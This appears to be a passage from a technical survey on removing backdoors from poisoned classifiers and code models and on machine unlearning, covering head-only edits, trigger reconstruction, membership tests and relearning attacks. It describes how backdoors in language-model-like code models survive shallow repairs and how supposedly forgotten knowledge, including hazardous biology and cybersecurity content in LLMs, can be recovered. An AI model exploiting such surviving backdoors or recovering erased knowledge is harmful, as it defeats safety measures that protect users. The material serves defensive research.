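Accuracy at detecting defects fell by less than a point, but it was only 63% to 65% before the repair, on a task with two possible answers. The matching task is stronger evidence that the repair preserves accuracy, because the models did well on it before the repair and slightly better afterwards. In StarCoder, a code model with about a billion weights, the method left attack success at only 2.9% and 5.2% on the two tasks. On the smaller models, the hardest of three attacks still succeeded 10% to 16% of the time after the repair.

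The main obstacle in these models was a lack of suitable examples. Even at a low poisoning rate, the representation distinguished triggered code from clean code well enough for a linear layer to use the difference. But the examples have to contain something close to the real trigger. When the researchers left out a step that narrows the search for the trigger, they failed to reconstruct it and attack success stayed at 100%.

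### Projecting the trigger out of an image classifier

Knowing the trigger is much less useful if the defender only removes a direction from h. Yu (2026) tested this in *InstantForget* on CIFAR-10 classifiers at a 10% poisoning rate. The defender had 5,000 pairs of images, one with the real trigger and one without, and projected out the main direction in which their representations differed. This reduced attack success to 14% when the trigger was a small patch, but left it at 68%, 89% and 94% for three triggers spread over the whole image. The *LEACE* edit, computed from the same kind of pairs, left attack success at 99% on average.

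The projected direction was almost parallel to the head's weights for the target class, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.97. It therefore carries evidence for genuine members of that class as well as the effect of the trigger. Projecting it out changes the model's answer only if

lead of the target class < fall in its score + rise in the best rival's score

For the triggers spread over the whole image, the target class's lead was usually too large for the projection to erase. Suppose the target class leads by 5 points. If the projection lowers its score by 3 and raises the runner-up's by 1, the target class still leads by 1.

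Yu did not fit a new head to correctly labelled triggered images. Fitting one could adjust every weight instead of removing a single direction. It might do better, since Min and colleagues removed a similar image-wide trigger at the same poisoning rate by retraining the head on clean images alone.

The final representation did contain information about the triggers. Yu's own method measures how far h lies from the average for clean images, adjusted for how much each direction normally varies. This distance separated triggered from clean images with an average AUC of 0.98. The method then replaces every suspicious h with the average for images outside the target class, which reduced attack success to 7%.

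But every flagged image then has the same representation, and therefore the same label, so the method blocks the attacker's label without restoring the right one. It also flags about a tenth of clean images, which lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 89%. Because the threshold makes the edit nonlinear, no change to the head's weights could reproduce it. The method failed on two of eight network designs and against attackers who had prepared for it.

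### Retraining the whole network with the trigger

Min, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned earlier layers as well as the final one in a 2024 follow-up, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. At a 5% poisoning rate, fine-tuning on real triggered images with correct labels reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 99.1% to 1.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.5%.

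This repair also lasted. After further training on a little poisoned data, attack success rose only to 2.2%, while models repaired by other methods, including feature shift tuning, soon relapsed. A low attack success rate just after a repair therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. The paper doesn't test the same images on the head alone, so it is unclear whether a new head would be enough for image classifiers at low poisoning rates.

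Defenders rarely have the real trigger, and substitutes are less reliable. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on correctly labelled substitute triggers often left attack success above 95%. The code models may have been an easier case because their triggers are short strings of tokens, which a search can reconstruct fairly closely.

### Recent work on larger models

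Recent methods for language models and other large models mostly change more than the output layer. *Critical-CoT* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on triggered inputs paired with answers that resist the attack. It adds clean examples because a model trained only on the triggered ones may often treat harmless inputs as attacks. The code models also needed both kinds of data.

The method in *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require knowing the trigger. It compares clean and backdoored versions of other language models to learn what weight changes a backdoor typically causes. It then finds the layers of the suspect model where similar changes appear and suppresses those changes.

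Two methods use triggered data to remove the backdoor, but they edit weights throughout the network. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reconstructs the trigger and trains a LoRA adapter on triggered inputs with their true labels. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) fine-tunes a copy of the model on triggered data to find the weight change associated with the backdoor, then subtracts that change from the original.

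## Making a classifier forget a class

Removing a backdoor is one case of machine unlearning, which means making a trained model lose what it learned from particular data. The data might be photographs that someone has asked a company to delete, images with wrong labels, or a whole class that a classifier should no longer recognize. The examples to forget are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set.

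The surest method is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set, but this takes a lot of compute. Methods that need less compute modify the existing model, and they are usually judged by how closely the result matches a retrained model. Weak unlearning requires only the outputs to match, while strong unlearning requires the whole model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. A final-layer edit can achieve weak unlearning but not strong unlearning, because it doesn't change the earlier layers, which were trained on the forgotten data.

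### Tests that see only outputs

The simplest test is accuracy. A model retrained without a class never predicts that class, so it scores 0% on the forget set. An unlearned model should also score 0% there and do as well as the retrained model on the other classes.

The other common test is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. This works because models are usually more confident about examples they have trained on. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to distinguish retained training images from test images by the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high when probability is spread over many classes. The membership score is the share of the forget set that this classifier labels as training data. The unlearned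 model's score should match the retrained model's, which is not necessarily zero.

### Head distillation

Jeon and colleagues then designed a method to show how little these tests require. Head distillation works as follows:

1. Copy the original model and freeze everything except the head.
2. Run the training images through the original model, and set the forgotten class's score to minus infinity. Its probability becomes zero, and the others grow in proportion until they add up to 1.
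3. Train the copy's head to reproduce these probabilities.

Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for deer to an image. If cat is the class to forget, the new head learns to give 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for deer.

The main test used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, whose head is a single linear layer. Every method in the table reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.1% or less. Test accuracy covers the other nine classes.

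| Method | Test accuracy | Membership score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 95.6% | 10.6% | 155 minutes |
| Head distillation | 95.2% | 2.1% | 6 seconds |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 95.1% | 0.2% | 6.4 minutes |
| Training on random labels for the forget set | 95.7% | 0.0% | 3.1 minutes |
| Raising the error on the forget set | 93.1% | 25.4% | 4.0 minutes |
| Fine-tuning that pushes weights towards zero | 94.9% | 1.6% | 3.0 minutes |
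| SALUN (random labels, most relevant weights only) | 95.4% | 0.0% | 3.5 minutes |

Head distillation came closest to the retrained model's membership score and second closest to its output probabilities. It was about 30 to 60 times faster than the other approximate methods and about 1,500 times faster than retraining. It also forgot five ImageNet classes in under 5 minutes, compared with 44 hours for retraining, with test accuracy only 0.3 points below the retrained model's. In the paper's longer comparison, three methods that also change earlier layers came closer on membership score. Head distillation is therefore not the best method even by output tests, but those tests alone would make it look like a serious option.

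The training step isn't strictly necessary. Setting a class's score to minus infinity is the same as lowering its bias without limit, so making that one number in b very negative would reproduce the target probabilities almost exactly. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) reports that several published methods push the forgotten class's bias below zero, and attributes part of their apparent forgetting to this.

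Other researchers have proposed editing only the head as a genuine unlearning method. *Layer Attack Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and Woo, 2023) shifts the h of each forgotten image until the old head assigns it to a neighbouring class, then trains the head to give the original h that neighbouring label. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this took 4.4 seconds, while retraining took 48 minutes. Accuracy was 0% on the forgotten class and 93.5% on the others, a point higher than the retrained model's.

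### Why editing one row can be enough

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) explain this success with neural collapse, in which each class's representations cluster around their average. Under full collapse, each class's row of weights also points from the centre of all the classes towards that average. They prove that adjusting only the head can then make accuracy on the forgotten class negligible while preserving accuracy on the rest.

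Suppose there are ten classes, and all images of a class have the same h, of length 1. The ten directions are spread as evenly as possible, so the dot product of any two is −1/9. The head uses these same directions as its rows. An image then scores 1 for its own class and −1/9 for every other class.

If the sign of the forgotten class's row is reversed, images of that class score −1 for it and −0.11 for each of the other nine, so the model never predicts it for them. Images of any other class still score 1 for their own class and 0.11 for the forgotten one, so their predicted labels don't change.

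Real networks follow this pattern less exactly, as Hill and colleagues found in their tests of neural collapse. But Gao and colleagues observed much the same pattern after applying established unlearning methods to whole networks. The rows for retained classes still matched their class averages, while the forgotten class's row no longer did. Although these methods could change the representation, much of their effect came from this mismatch between h and the head.

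### The information difference index

Jeon and colleagues measure how much information about the forgotten class remains in a network by estimating the mutual information I(Z;Y) between a layer's output Z and a label Y. Y is 1 for images from the forget set and 0 for the rest. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. When one image in ten belongs to the forgotten class, the uncertainty before Z is known is about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.47 bits for a layer that identifies the class perfectly and zero for a layer that carries no information about it.

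To estimate it for a given layer, they freeze the network up to that layer, give the later layers new random weights, and train those layers to match each image with its Y. This nonlinear probe gives a lower bound, because a better probe might give a higher estimate.

The information difference index (IDI) compares three models:

IDI = Σ(I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ(I_original − I_retrained)

Jeon and colleagues sum over the outputs of the last two blocks of a ResNet-18, or the last three blocks of a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, because earlier layers hardly differ between the original and retrained models. If the totals are 0.90 for the original model, 0.70 for the retrained one and 0.85 for the unlearned one, the index is (0.85 − 0.70)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.75. An index of 1 means that the unlearned model has kept as much information as the original, 0 means that it has no more than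 the retrained model, and a negative value means that it has even less.

Head distillation scores exactly 1, as any final-layer edit must, because the layers before the head are the original ones. The scores of the other methods are more informative:

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class | ImageNet, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Head distillation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SALUN | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Random labels | 0.83 | 1.00 |
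| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Raising the error on the forget set | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.52 |
| COLA | 0.01 | 0.04 |

SCRUB trains the model to agree with the original model on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. It looks almost perfect on CIFAR-10 but keeps half of the extra information on ImageNet, so a good score on one data set doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

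COLA, the researchers' own method, changes the representation directly. It first trains the earlier layers to pull each retained class into a tight cluster, which forces images of the forgotten class into the other classes' clusters, and then fine-tunes the whole network on the retain set. On CIFAR-10 this took 4.9 minutes, nearly 50 times as long as head distillation.

A low index can also mean that a method has damaged the network in general. Retraining the last ten layers on ImageNet gave an index of −0.05, but test accuracy was only 65.8%, compared with 75.9% for full retraining. The index also requires a retrained model, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. Jeon and colleagues show that another unlearned model can serve as the reference without changing the ranking, but a score of zero then means only that a method is as good as that model. With one such reference, SCRUB's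 score on CIFAR-10 rose from −0.06 to 0.22.

### Recovering the forgotten class

A more direct test is to try to get the class back. Jeon and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 model a new random head, froze the other layers, and trained the head on a random 2% of the original training data, or 1,000 images, about 100 of them from the forgotten class. The model that had been retrained without the forgotten class reached at most 41% accuracy on new images of that class, while models produced by SALUN, random labels and a third method all exceeded 82%. A head-distilled model does exactly as well as the original model in this test, because both feed the same h to the new head.

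A high probe score doesn't by itself prove that a model retains information about a forgotten class, because features learned from other classes can be enough to recognize a class the network was never trained on. It is therefore essential to compare the score with that of a model retrained without that class. When Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on CIFAR-10 models, accuracy on the forgotten class was 94.0% for the original model, 92.6% for SALUN and 77.4% for a retrained model. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model's probe scored 85.2%, higher than the original's 75.0%.

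The size of the gap also depends on the set-up. In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han (2024) found a probe accuracy of 92.9% for the original CIFAR-10 model and 65.4% for the retrained one. They also confirmed that the output tests are easy to pass, since fine-tuning only the final linear layer on a small sample of the retain set reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% in all three data sets.

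*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) found similar gaps with a newer method, DELETE. Models unlearned with DELETE correctly classified 0% to 28% of images from the forgotten classes, but linear probes reached 76% to 98%. The paper's relearning attack restored accuracy on those classes to between 92% and 100%.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, set a stricter standard and compared unlearned models with ten retrained ones. They prove that a model can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained model while having different representations. With a linear head, for example, doubling every h and halving W changes no output. A difference in representation therefore does not necessarily mean that the model retains knowledge of the forgotten class.

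Yong and colleagues measured how similarly two networks represent the forgotten class, on a scale where 1 means equivalently. Retrained models averaged 0.80 with one another. SCRUB scored 0.52 against the retrained models, lower than the original model's 0.58. So a network can hold little extra information about a class, as SCRUB seems to on CIFAR-10 when measured by the IDI, and still represent the class quite differently from a retrained network. Yong and colleagues also report that such mismatches can make it easier to recover the class by fine-tuning on a few of its images.

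### When changing the outputs is enough

Suppose a company runs a classifier on its own servers, shows users only the chosen label, and wants the classifier to stop using one of the labels. Editing the final layer does this completely. The edit takes seconds, and users have no access to h.

Showing the probabilities as well is riskier. In the ten-class example, a head-distilled model would give every forgotten image equal probabilities for the nine other classes. A user who noticed this flat pattern could recognize the forgotten class. Flat probabilities also have high entropy, which counts in the membership test as a sign that an image was not in the training data, so the same pattern may help the model pass that test.

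If the company releases the weights, anyone with about a hundred labelled images of the class can fit a new head that recognizes it. If the company used the bias edit, they only need to raise the class's bias. The company could also undo the forgetting by accident if it later trains the head on data that includes a few images of the class, because the information needed to recognize the class is still in h.

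Privacy law is the hardest case for head-only forgetting. Seo and colleagues note that European and Californian law lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Kim and colleagues present their head-only method as a response to this right, and show that it stops a face classifier from identifying one of ten people. The earlier layers still contain everything they learned from that person's photographs, so 0% accuracy on that person is weak evidence of erasure. What the law requires of a trained model is a separate question.

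Personal data are also usually scattered across classes, which makes output tests even less informative. When Jeon and colleagues chose 500 images from each CIFAR-10 class to forget, the retrained model still classified 96.1% of them correctly, because they resemble the images that remain. Head distillation gave 96.4%, and its membership score was 77.5%, close to the retrained model's 75.1%. Its test accuracy was 2.5 points lower, but the forgetting scores don't show that the earlier layers were unchanged.

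### Language models

Unlearning in language models usually aims to remove particular facts, texts or hazardous knowledge. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it often leaves them in the hidden representations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small decoder at each layer to write out the supposedly forgotten content from that layer's representation. On three standard benchmarks, it finds that various unlearning methods mainly make the rest of the model insensitive to the knowledge rather than erasing it. It also argues that multiple-choice tests can miss this, because a decoder may still write out the answers when the model fails every question. As with linear probes, these results need caution, because a decoder can learn some of the content from its own training.

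Further training can bring the knowledge back, much as fine-tuning can undo a chat model's safety training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that later training easily reverses changes to the dominant components, the directions in which representations vary most, while changes to minor components last longer. The paper's method therefore targets the minor components, and less of the knowledge returned after retraining in tests that included hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Editing only the output layer changes neither kind of component, so it doesn't protect in this way against someone who can train the model further.
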